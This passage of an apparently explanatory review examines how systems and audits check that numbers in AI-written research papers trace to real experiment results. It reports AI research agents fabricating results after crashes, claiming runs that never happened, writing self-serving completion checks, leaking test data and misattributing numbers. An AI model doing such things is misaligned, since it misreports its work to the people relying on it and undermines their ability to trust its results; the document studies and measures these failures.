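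The experiments run in a container with no network connection, and the experiment code has to report its measurements through a small program that it can't modify. The system builds a registry from these reports, a list of every value the experiments produced. For each condition, such as method A on a particular test, the registry holds the average, the standard deviation and the result of each run. The agent that writes the paper can read the registry but can't change it.

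Software fills in the paper's tables directly from the registry and passes them to the writing agent, which writes the text, including any numbers in it. A checker then extracts each number and looks for it among the registry's values for the same condition. If a number in the abstract, the experiments section or the results section has no match, the system rejects the whole paper. In other sections, it replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder.

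This should catch a number that the writing agent made up, but it may not catch a real number used in the wrong place. Because the registry includes individual runs, an agent could apparently report a method's best run as its average, and the number would still match. That would matter for a method like the one in Youssef's study whose score varied widely with the random seed.

The registry also accepts whatever the experiment code reports. The system looks for typed-in results before an experiment starts, so it might well catch `gap = 3.2`. But if the code draws ten random scores and reports them, the registry will probably record them as measurements.

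Liu and colleagues tested the check by removing it. They ran the system on ten machine-learning topics, with three attempts at each, and kept the best paper for each topic. A paper counted as accepted if its quality score was at least 5 out of 10.

| | Accepted papers | Accepted papers with values missing from every measurement record |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Without the check | 5 of 10 | 3 |

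Without the check, the system appeared to do better, but manual inspection showed that three of its five accepted papers contained numbers that no experiment had produced. The scoring evidently rewarded these made-up numbers. Ten topics are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the comparison is a good reason not to judge research agents by review scores alone.

The check also makes the system fail more often, and more openly. In a separate test that varied the amount of human involvement, 13 of 70 runs produced no valid paper. Eleven of these stopped at the drafting stage, where the system won't draft a paper if the experiments have produced no usable measurement. A system without this rule could have written papers from those runs anyway. The causes of the eleven failures included missing software packages, datasets that wouldn't load, and experiments too large for the time available.

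### Eight methods with a score of zero

One of the ten topics, a comparison of cross-validation methods, shows what the registry can't do. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by holding back parts of the existing data in turn. Working alone, AutoResearchClaw planned a comparison of eight strategies, and all eight had an estimation bias of exactly zero and no variation.

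The experiment had clearly gone wrong, since eight different strategies shouldn't produce identical results. But the zeros were real measurements, so they went into the registry, and the paper passed the check because its numbers matched them. Another part of the system detected the identical results and issued a warning, but the run continued. The finished paper scored 4 out of 10.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the topic with written guidance at several stages, the system compared nine procedures and found differences between them. The guidance told it to make sure the strategies gave different results and to avoid claims the logs didn't support. The resulting paper scored 8. The guidance came from a script rather than a person reacting to the run, so the result doesn't show that a human supervisor would have spotted the problem in time.

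### Matching a sentence to a line in a log

A registry lookup checks whether a number exists somewhere among the measurements for a condition. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes the link more specific by requiring the writing model to name the source of each claim. For a measured value, the source is normally a numbered line in the experiment log.

Google's ScientistOne starts with an outline instead of a draft, and tags every factual claim in it with its source. The model writes this outline from the log, the scores, the code and notes on earlier papers. Software checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the best run. The model then reviews the outline for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and rewrites it to fix any problems these checks found. The system can repeat the checks and the rewrite once. If too few claims have support at the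 end, it abandons the paper.

Next, the model turns the outline into a paper, again tagging its sentences. A tag looks like this:

```text
{source: "experimental_log.md:41"}
```

A program called the Claim Verifier extracts the number from the sentence and compares it with the number in line 41 of the log. It also checks up to three lines above and below, and it allows for differences in units, such as seconds and milliseconds. Two numbers match if they are within 5% of each other. The model then rewrites or removes the sentences that failed and strips out all the tags.

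In 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims, of which 627 (98.1%) matched. Meng and colleagues checked the other 12 and concluded that only two to four were real mismatches. In the rest, the verifier had misclassified other text as results, such as the size of an "80GB GPU" and a subscript in a formula, which it read as the number −1.

A match within 5% can hide a lot. Suppose the log gives method A's score as 80.6 and its lead over method B as 3.2 points:

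| Sentence in the paper | Value in the log | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A scores 80.6%. | 80.6 | None | Match |
| Method A scores 81.2%. (the outdated score) | 80.6 | 0.7% | Match |
| Method A scores 77.4%. (method B's score) | 80.6 | 4.0% | Match |
| Method A leads by 3.8 points. | 3.2 | 19% | No match |
| Method A leads by 3.2 points on the test questions. (they were practice questions) | 3.2 | None | Match |

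The verifier would catch the outdated gap but miss the outdated score it came from. It would also accept a paper that swapped the two methods' scores. A correctly rounded 80.6 comes from a value between 80.55 and 80.65, but the 5% rule accepts a range about 80 times as wide.

The tolerance is also large compared with the differences that ScientistOne's own papers discuss. One of its tasks was to send data between cloud computing centres as cheaply as possible. ScientistOne's best solution cost 618.08, and the human experts' cost 626.24. These are 1.3% apart, so the verifier could accept either number in place of the other.

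Of the 627 claims, the main score in each paper has to pass the separate check against the best run, and most of the others may match the log exactly. A loose tolerance also makes sense for a phrase such as "about 80%". But readers can't tell from the 98.1% figure how many numbers are correct to the last printed digit. Meng and colleagues could find out by rerunning the same program with a rounding rule.

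Removing the tags is harder to justify. Readers of a published ScientistOne paper can't trace a number back to the log unless they also have the tagged draft. In data-to-paper, the links stay in the finished paper.

### Reruns by a rival's builders

Meng and colleagues also reran submitted programs and compared the scores with those in the papers. They did this for ScientistOne and four other systems, including AutoResearchClaw, on a set of computer-systems problems. All 12 of the ScientistOne scores they could test were right, compared with 5 of 12 for AutoResearchClaw.

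They were testing a competitor on tasks it wasn't built for, and they acknowledge that its own developers might have got better results. Some of the failures also had innocent causes. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when the programs ran on their own, one task used a slightly different scoring program, and another had scores that varied from run to run. Still, the missing files expose a gap in the design, because a registry can show that a number came from some experiment even when the code that readers receive can't reproduce it.

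One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The system had calculated a different quantity, the sum of some squared lengths, and presented it as the score. A check that looks only for the value would miss this error, because the system did calculate that number.

ScientistOne made a comparable error in describing a method. One of its papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the program was a fixed set of routing rules and never called a language model. Meng and colleagues found that the description matched the code in the other 14 papers, although an AI judge made that assessment and people checked only a sample.

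### Claims and evidence instead of a paper

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026; a different team from AutoResearchClaw's) propose replacing the paper altogether. They argue that ordinary papers leave out too much for an AI agent to work with. They found that the PDFs of 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements experts had drawn up for reproducing them.

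The Agent-Native Research Artifact is a folder of plain files in four parts. The first holds the reasoning, including a list of claims; the second holds the code and its settings; the third records what the researchers tried, including dead ends; and the fourth holds the raw results. Software or a person can still produce a readable paper from the folder, but the folder is the primary record.

Each claim is an entry with fixed fields. For methods A and B, it might look like this:

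| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | Method A scores higher than method B on the test questions |
| Status | Supported |
| Falsification criteria | Method B scores as high or higher on the same questions |
| Proof | Experiment E03 |

Experiment E03 has its own entry, which describes the test and links to a results file with the exact scores. Software can follow these links and report any that are broken. The explicit falsification criteria are useful because claims in ordinary papers rarely come with a description of what would prove them wrong.

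The proposal includes a certificate called the ARA Seal, with three levels. The first takes seconds and checks that the files are complete and that every reference points to something that exists. For the second, an AI auditor spends a few minutes judging whether the evidence fits the claim, without running any code. For a claim that one part of a method causes an improvement, for instance, the auditor looks for an experiment that isolates that part. This examines the meaning of a claim more deeply than comparing numbers can, but it relies on a language model's judgement.

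At the third level, another AI agent runs a small version of the experiments, which can take hours or days. Liu, Pei and colleagues give it the code and a description of the method, but withhold the results file so that it can't copy the results. This seems a sensible precaution, since some agents in *PRBench* invented their results.

The rerun tests only the direction of a result. If method A beats method B in the small experiment, the claim passes, whether the original lead was 3.2 points, 3.8 or 0.1. Even with the numbers withheld, an agent that judges the claim itself needs to know which method is supposed to win. It could then report that winner without running anything, unless someone checks its log. A claim that would take too much computing to test is labelled "unverified".

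The system can also convert old papers, and a PDF alone is enough to produce a valid folder. The results files can then presumably contain only the numbers printed in the PDF. The first level of the seal would confirm that each claim leads to a results file, even though nobody has seen the original measurements.

In the builders' tests, AI agents answered 93.7% of questions about a piece of research correctly when they worked from these folders, compared with 72.4% when they had the paper and its code. Their success rate in reproducing experiments rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. These results suggest that the format makes research easier for agents to use, but the tests didn't measure how many false numbers the seal would catch.

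### Binding the words as well as the number

Most of these systems leave the words around a number to the writer. Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, try to bind some of the words too. They use Fluid, a programming language that keeps track of which data each result depends on. In Fluid, a sentence about methods A and B could look like this:

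```text
Method A is ${trendWord (model_ "A").acc (model_ "B").acc betterWorse} than method B.
```

The expression compares the two accuracy scores and prints "better" or "worse". If a correction lowers A's score to 77.0, the word changes to "worse". An ordinary inline expression would have produced the awkward "leads by -0.4 points" from the first example in this report. When readers hover over the word, the page highlights the two scores it depends on.

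Few authors would want to write such expressions by hand, so an AI model proposes them. The author starts with finished text and a data table. The model suggests phrases it might be able to calculate, and the author picks one. The model then writes an expression for that phrase, and software checks that the expression runs and reproduces the original text exactly. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to a limited number of times. The author then looks at the highlighted data and accepts or rejects the result.

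Sometimes the model's expression keeps giving a different answer from the text because the author made a mistake. The author can then correct the text to match the data, so the tool also helps check facts.

The software's checks would also accept an expression that prints the right word without using the data, much like `gap = 3.2`. But the page would then have no data to highlight, so an attentive author should notice.

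Piscitelli and colleagues tested the tool with GPT-4o, an older model, on descriptions of tables from scientific articles. It produced a correct expression in 74.9% of cases. When they hid the words that the expression was supposed to produce, this fell to 57.1%. The results varied greatly with the kind of phrase:

| Kind of phrase | Correct |
|---|---|
| Highest or lowest value | 97% |
| A value taken directly from the table | 77.3% |
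| Comparison, such as "better than" | Over 68% |
| Difference between two values | 20% |
| Rank, such as "second lowest" | 0% |

The tool might well have done poorly on the simplest example in this report, the gap between methods A and B, because that gap is a difference between two values. A newer model would probably do better.

The most useful part of the evaluation tests whether the expressions still work when the data change. The researchers edited the tables by hand, worked out what each phrase should then be, and ran the expressions again. Of 300 runs, 121 included at least one expression that failed this test, although 42 of those runs eventually succeeded. In one case, the text described a model called LSTM, but the expression took the running time from the row for a different model, LSTM2. The expression gave the right answer with the original table, so nobody would have noticed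 the error without changing the data.

This number was misattributed but happened to have the correct value. This case supports the earlier advice to test a binding by changing the input file. The researchers currently use this test only to evaluate the tool, but they plan to build it in so that authors can use it.

Piscitelli and colleagues expect the tool to have trouble with "slightly better" and "sharply declining", because people disagree about what these phrases mean. They haven't yet studied "around 50%".

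### Scripts that come with the paper

Authors can get some of the same protection without a special system by writing their own scripts to check the numbers, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* and Youssef's paper do. If the authors publish the script, readers can inspect it and run it again, which they can't do with a check that ran inside a research agent and left no trace in the paper. But the authors decide which numbers a script covers, and a pass can mean very little if the check is faulty, as Youssef's was.

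### Insertion, meaning and control of the evidence

| Design | Does software insert the number or check it afterwards? | Does the check cover meaning? | Can the writer alter the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| data-to-paper | Inserts calculated values, checks the links on the rest | No, only the value and its source | Not the output files, but the same system writes the code behind them |
| AutoResearchClaw | Inserts the tables, checks the numbers in the text | No, only the value within one condition | No, the writer can only read the registry |
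| ScientistOne | Checks afterwards | Not for individual numbers, though an AI reviewer looks for exaggerated claims | An agent in the same system keeps the log |
| Agent-Native Research Artifact | Checks the references, and sometimes reruns the code | Partly, through an AI auditor | Yes, but the version history records the change |
| Fluid | Inserts numbers and some words | Partly, if the author inspects the highlighted data | The AI only proposes expressions, and the author supplies the data |
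| Authors' own scripts | Usually checks afterwards | No | Yes |

Where possible, inserting numbers from code is more reliable than checking them in a finished text, because the software doesn't have to search for the results. A checker has to work out which numbers are results, and it can get this wrong, as ScientistOne's trouble with the "80GB GPU" shows. It can also miss a result that contains no digits, such as "twice as fast". But insertion requires a person or model to write an expression for every result, and in the Fluid tests a quarter of those expressions were wrong.

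None of the numerical checks can reliably detect a real value in the wrong sentence. This is a serious limitation because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed numbers to be much more common than missing ones. If the finished paper keeps its links, readers can catch some of these errors. Someone who clicks on method A's score and arrives at the row for method B will see the mistake. Kosmos, an AI system whose reports cite the notebooks behind their statements, also relies on readers to catch such errors.

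AutoResearchClaw has the clearest protection against a dishonest or careless writer, but errors can also arise elsewhere in the system, and its read-only registry would preserve a bad measurement. ScientistOne has an advantage here, apart from its log, because a program supplied with the benchmark produced the scores in its main tests. An outsider could run that program on the same code to check the scores. Most research has no ready-made scoring program, and Meng and colleagues say they haven't yet built or tested the checks that fields such as biology would need.

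## Audits of AI-written papers against their own files

When an agent's working files are public, anyone can check whether its paper matches them, even if the paper has no built-in links between numbers and code. Two large audits of this kind in 2026 both found that papers often describe something slightly different from what the agent did.

### Made-up results in 2025

An earlier, smaller study shows why auditors need the files. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent then running on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In the logs, when a program crashed or a package wouldn't install, the agent tended to generate plausible results and carry on, even if it had been instructed not to fabricate anything.

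Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the text alone. One noticed that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored close to 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs found more cases than the reviewers, who mostly read the papers. Ten tasks are too few to establish a general rate, and the model is long out of date.

### The integrity check that 21 of 135 papers passed

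*Into the Unknown* provides a much larger set of papers with their files. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming work. One scientist wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its answer became useless. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

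An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against a list of integrity conditions written for that problem. A submission failed if it broke any condition. Only 21 passed: 11 by GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. If meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, 31 would have passed, all from the same three agents.

The 114 failures had these causes, and many submissions had several:

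| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the baseline, the existing method used for comparison | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

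Many of the mismatches were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who read the judge's reasons, mention one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A third paper described a physical model with a term that the final simulation never applied.

Some false claims of completed work came from faulty checks that the agents had written themselves. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two problem sizes, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from that script instead of the plan. It reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Youssef's check failed for much the same reason, since it read only a file generated from the records it was supposed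 to test.

The two benchmarks used different tasks and definitions, so they can't show a trend, and finding only two hard-coded submissions doesn't establish that agents had nearly stopped inventing results by 2026. Describing experiments nobody ran is also a kind of invention, and the judge found false claims of completed work in half of the submissions.

### Numbers that belong to another result

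The judge's verdicts apply to whole submissions, so they don't show how individual numbers went wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They left out whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many unrelated values. For each remaining number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

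| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but only for a different result | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting, or an error in extraction) | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the files under a different result. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that software had already traced, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The weighted figures also imply that about a quarter to a third of all reported results lacked support.

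The misattributed numbers followed a few patterns:

| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| An average over three random seeds | The result for a single seed |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of a model | The error of a different version |
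| A 1.57-fold increase in a type of quantum operation | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

The last row looks different from the others, because an agent reporting a ratio is unlikely to have copied a time by mistake. The 1.57 more probably came from somewhere else and matches the timer by coincidence. Under their rules, the annotators still put such numbers in the "different result" group.

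Coincidences like this are common because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by shifting real numbers from the papers by seven units in the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and searching the files for the altered values. About 88% of the altered values appeared somewhere in the files, almost the same as the share of unsupported numbers that did (89%). A made-up number would therefore often have received the same label as a misattributed one.

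This weakens the headline finding but doesn't overturn it. The fidelity of 0.9992 and the single seed reported as an average look like real mix-ups, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line such as a timer. But they don't give a count for each pattern, so it's unclear how far the 81% should come down. The six numbers missing from the files weren't necessarily invented. Some were quoted from earlier papers, and others seem to have been calculated during the writing and never saved.

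The labels seem fairly dependable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94%. That figure includes four labels that the first annotator revised after a check against the written rules, and agreement was noticeably lower without those revisions. Both annotators belonged to the research team. The sample of 18 papers, all from one benchmark, is a small base for general claims about AI-written research.

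### How the checker traces a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that tries to trace each number automatically, without using an AI model. It extracts the numbers from the paper's LaTeX source and collects every number in the agent's result files and logs. It ignores the agent's prose and code, since a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. The program then applies three tests.

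The first is a value match. An entry in the files matches if it rounds to the printed number, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749. For percentages, 0.0804 also matches 8.04%.

The second test is a context score, which measures how many words the paper and the entry have in common. For a number in a sentence, the program takes the words around it. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, the column heading and the caption. On the other side, it takes the name of the entry and the name of its file. If C is the set of words from the paper and E the set from the entry, the score is

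s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

If the sentence supplies nine words and the entry four, with three in common, together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.32. A long entry with many unrelated words scores lower because those words enlarge C ∪ E. The program keeps the best score among the matching entries, and the number passes if that score is at least 0.12.

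The third test guards against chance matches. The program makes ten decoys by changing the number slightly, up and down. For 0.8749, these run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749 itself. The program then looks for each decoy in the files and scores it against the same sentence. The original number passes only if it scores higher than all ten, because if a wrong value scores just as well, the words around the number don't identify it.

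A number that passes all three tests is "certified". Here is how they work on two numbers from the sample:

| | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper reports | A "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits | The result of a "raw-sensor encoder" |
| Matching entries | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | `half_chain_entropy_bits`, 0.87487 | A setting in a training profile |
| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Verdict | Certified | Not certified |
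| Human label | Traceable | In the files, but only for a different result |

The entry for 0.8749 has almost the same name as the quantity in the sentence, and none of the decoys scores as high. The value 0.1000 appears throughout the files, but even its best match is a setting chosen before the experiment. That match scored only 0.01 below the threshold, so the checker nearly certified the number.

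### What the checker accepts and misses

The value match is useless on its own. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

Using all three tests, the checker certified 85 of the 211 real results in the sample, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. The researchers had fixed its thresholds before labelling anything, which makes this figure more convincing. In eight papers set aside for a final test, it was right about 27 of the 29 numbers it certified.

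The checker achieves this accuracy by leaving most numbers undecided. After weighting, it certified about 23% of the results in the held-out papers. But 57% of the uncertified numbers in those papers were traceable, as were 72% in the papers used for development, so treating "not certified" as "false" would produce more wrong accusations than right ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, it found the correct entry but the context score fell just short, usually because the sentence reported several numbers. For 6, the decoys scored equally well, as happens in a dense grid of similar results. For the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the correct one. Agents could avoid some of these misses by giving their results clear, specific names.

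The researchers also gave the same task to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It saw the surrounding text and the three best matches, as the human annotators did, but couldn't open other files. On the 129 results that nobody had used to tune any of the methods, 94 of which were traceable, the outcome was:

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
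| Value match alone | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| AI model | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Checker and AI model agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

In this table, the AI model finds far more of the traceable numbers than the checker does at the same precision. However, it was also much more likely to accept unsupported numbers. Across the full sample, it accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that belonged to another result, while the checker accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. The two work best together, because a number that both accept is almost certainly traceable, and the AI model can help a person decide which of the remaining numbers to look at first.

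Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the 99 of 135 submissions it could handle. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The figure for Astra comes from four papers with 113 numbers in total, because Astra's other papers exceeded the time or storage limits or had no suitable numbers.

### A bound number can belong to the wrong method

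A misattributed number can occur in a fully executable paper. Suppose an agent's file `runs.json` holds the results for the proposed method and the baseline, and the paper contains this code:

```python
import json
runs = json.load(open("runs.json"))
fid = runs["baseline"]["final_fid"]
```

The source sentence reads, "The proposed method reaches a fidelity of `` `{python} fid` ``." The build prints 0.9992, which is the baseline's value, and every rebuild on any computer prints the same number. If the authors rerun the experiment and the baseline changes, the sentence will update to the baseline's new value, which is still wrong for the proposed method.

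Halving every value in `runs.json` would expose a typed-in constant, but not an expression that reads the baseline's fidelity in a sentence about the proposed method, because the baseline's value is halved too. To find this error, a reader has to change one entry at a time. If changing the proposed method's value doesn't change the number in the sentence, the expression must be reading something else.

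Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files, instead of retyping them, would remove most of the misattribution they saw. They didn't test this, and it seems too optimistic. Insertion would prevent copying errors, such as taking a number from the line below the right one in a long log. But somebody still has to choose which entry to insert, and an agent that confuses the baseline with the proposed method can make the same mistake when it writes `runs["baseline"]`.

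Inserting the value does make the mistake easier to see, because the word "baseline" appears in the code for a sentence about the proposed method. Code can also generate a whole table by taking each row's label and value from the same record. Each label then matches its value unless the record itself is mislabelled, but this doesn't help with a sentence that quotes the table.

The study doesn't show how much difference binding makes, although some of the agents did insert numbers with macros. The checker replaces each macro with its value before processing the paper, so it can't distinguish an inserted 0.9992 from a typed one, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report separate error rates for the two. The papers' LaTeX source is public, so somebody could count how many of the 53 unsupported numbers the agents had typed. Agents that use macros may also be more careful in other ways, so a fair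 test would have to assign the same agent to one method or the other at random.

### How much depends on the AI judge

GPT-6 Astra was the only judge of the submissions, passing 21 and failing 114, and it also wrote the most successful submissions. To see how much this mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions under the same instructions and conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two models gave the same verdict on 22.

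Both judges found the fewest problems in submissions from OpenAI's agents, more in those from Anthropic's, and the most in those from agents built on open models. So the ranking doesn't seem to come from GPT-6 Astra favouring its own maker. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra with every group, especially with Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Nobody checked which judge was right when they disagreed, so the true number of sound submissions could be well above or below 21.

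The benchmark's comparison with human experts doesn't settle this either. The scientists read three AI-written follow-ups to each of their papers and made 41 criticisms about whether the follow-ups had met their goals. The judge agreed with all 41. But the scientists weren't asked to trace numbers to logs or compare the text with the code, which is what the integrity conditions are about.

The judge may also have looked at too few numbers. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 nearly as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. Only two or three of the judge's conditions for each submission concerned traceable numbers, so it probably focused on the main results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of Opus's uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but came from crowded sentences, while others were calculated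 during the writing and weren't in any file. That sample is too small to show which explanation accounts for most of the gap.

### Code that reproduces the number with a different method

The second audit, *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reran the code. It started with 188 repositories produced by AutoSOTA, a system of AI agents that tries to improve on published machine-learning results. Each repository was meant to hold a report, the code and the experimental results.

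Shen and colleagues could audit only 96 of them. Of the other 92, three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a file of trained model weights, the same problem that stopped many human-written notebooks from running. The researchers count these 92 as unverifiable, not as wrong.

For the remaining 96, they established the facts largely by hand. Three AI models searched each repository for places where the code departed from the report, and three of the researchers then verified every suspected problem. They also looked through the repositories where the models had found nothing. AI agents reran the experiments, and the researchers examined the logs, repeating some of the failed runs themselves. Together, the reading and the reruns give four groups:

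| | Reported results reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy found in the code | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| At least one discrepancy | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

The eight repositories in the second row reproduce the reported numbers, but with code that differs from what the report describes. A check that only reran the experiments would have approved all eight. The code differed from the report in 24% of the repositories that reproduced their results and 32% of those that didn't, so in this sample a successful rerun hardly changed the chance of a mismatch.

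One report said a technique called propensity-feature augmentation had lowered the error on a standard medical dataset from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The code ran, but it used a different technique. Readers who wanted the same improvement in their own work would have tried the wrong method.

The kinds of discrepancy were:

| Discrepancy | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code does something substantially different from the description | 10 |
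| Test data or answers leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| The stated settings aren't the ones in the code | 4 |
| A described method is missing from the code | 4 |
| A method exists in the code but never runs | 1 |
| Hard-coded results | 1 |
| Fabricated dataset | 0 |
| Other, such as missing dependencies or exposed passwords | 6 |

The leaks deserve attention because a rerun can't reveal them. If a model has seen the test answers during training, its score will be too high every time. Hard-coded results were rare here as well, with one case in 96 repositories. (The first seven rows add up to only 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories is there only because of an "other" problem, which may have little to do with its results.)

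For most of the 63 repositories that didn't reproduce their results, the failure doesn't show that the results were wrong. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun reached only 30.66. The full method couldn't run because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page saved under the model's name. Shen and colleagues blame most of the failures on obstacles of this kind. They don't say how many reruns finished properly and still gave a different number.

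AutoSOTA was the only system Shen and colleagues could find that had released reports and code in large numbers, and its builders may have published only the more successful runs. They found discrepancies in 29% of the repositories, whereas 67% of *Into the Unknown* submissions had a paper that didn't match the code. This difference doesn't show that AutoSOTA's reports are more accurate, because the *Into the Unknown* judge could fail a submission for running nine seeds instead of ten, while Shen and colleagues were mainly looking for substantial differences.

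### An AI auditor with many false alarms

Shen and colleagues used these results to test ReAgent, their automated auditor. ReAgent first breaks the report into claims, each with its dataset, settings and reported value, and finds the code that should support each one. It then runs the experiments. It may fix a file path or install a missing package but may not change the method. When a run can't finish because a file is missing, ReAgent marks the claim as blocked instead of mismatched, as it did for the image-quality score.

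ReAgent correctly judged whether the code matched the report in 78% of the repositories, and whether the results could be reproduced in 91%. It got both right in 71%. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, got both right in 35% using the same underlying model. Codex sometimes took shortcuts. In one case it ran a simplified version of an experiment and concluded that the reported improvement could not be verified, while ReAgent ran the full version and got exactly the reported score of 99.42.

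ReAgent's 78% accuracy is only modestly better than the 71% an auditor would get by always answering "no discrepancy", since 68 of the 96 repositories had none. Judging from its published scores, ReAgent flagged 39 repositories, 23 of them correctly, and missed 5 of the 28 with real discrepancies. It caught seven of the eight that reproduced their numbers with different code. This makes it useful for deciding which repositories a person should read first, but 16 of its 39 warnings were false alarms, so a warning alone is not enough reason to reject a paper.

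### Most systems publish code but not the records of their runs

Both audits depended on unusually generous releases of files. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed what 24 automated research systems make public:

| Released or disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected from the attempts | 16 (67%) |
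| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

An execution trace records what the system did during a run. With the code but no trace, an auditor can find a method that departs from its description, as Shen and colleagues did, but needs the saved results to find a misattributed number, such as the 0.9992 that belongs to the baseline. Without those results, the auditor has to rerun the experiments and hope that the new numbers are close enough to the old ones to show which method produced each.

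The survey probably overstates how many systems an outsider could audit, because Ding and colleagues recorded what each system had released but didn't test whether any of the code ran. Among AutoSOTA's repositories, missing code ruled out only 10 of the 188, while missing data and model files ruled out nearly eight times as many.

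## Expert checks of AI reports that cite their notebooks

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, documents its work more fully than most research agents by linking every statement in its reports to either a notebook containing an analysis or a published paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to judge a sample of these statements, and the scientists rated 79.4% accurate. But the scientists were told not to open the links, so the test can't show whether the links help anyone find an error.

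### From a dataset to a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research question, and the system works on them in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, each a data analysis or a literature search run by a separate AI session. The analysis sessions save their code and output as Jupyter notebooks. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared store called the world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. At the end it writes up three or four discoveries, with a link for each statement and figure.

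These links bind numbers to code less tightly than an inline expression does. They lead to a whole session rather than a line of code, and a language model apparently still writes the numbers in the text.

### Judging 102 statements without the links

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. The experts' task depended on the kind of statement:

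| Kind of statement | What the expert did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same dataset independently | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Searched for supporting papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation, combining results or literature | Judged whether the conclusion followed from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

(The paper gives only the percentages for each kind, but they imply these counts.)

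Keeping the experts away from the links was a sensible way to get independent judgements, because someone who reads Kosmos's code first may repeat its mistakes. But it also meant that nobody tested whether each link led to the right evidence, which can't be assumed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention an audit of AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

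In one refuted statement, from a study of mouse brains, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between a type of membrane fat and carnosine, a small molecule in the brain. The expert found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. The expert found the problem by starting again from the data. If the mix-up was in the notebook, rerunning it would have repeated the error.

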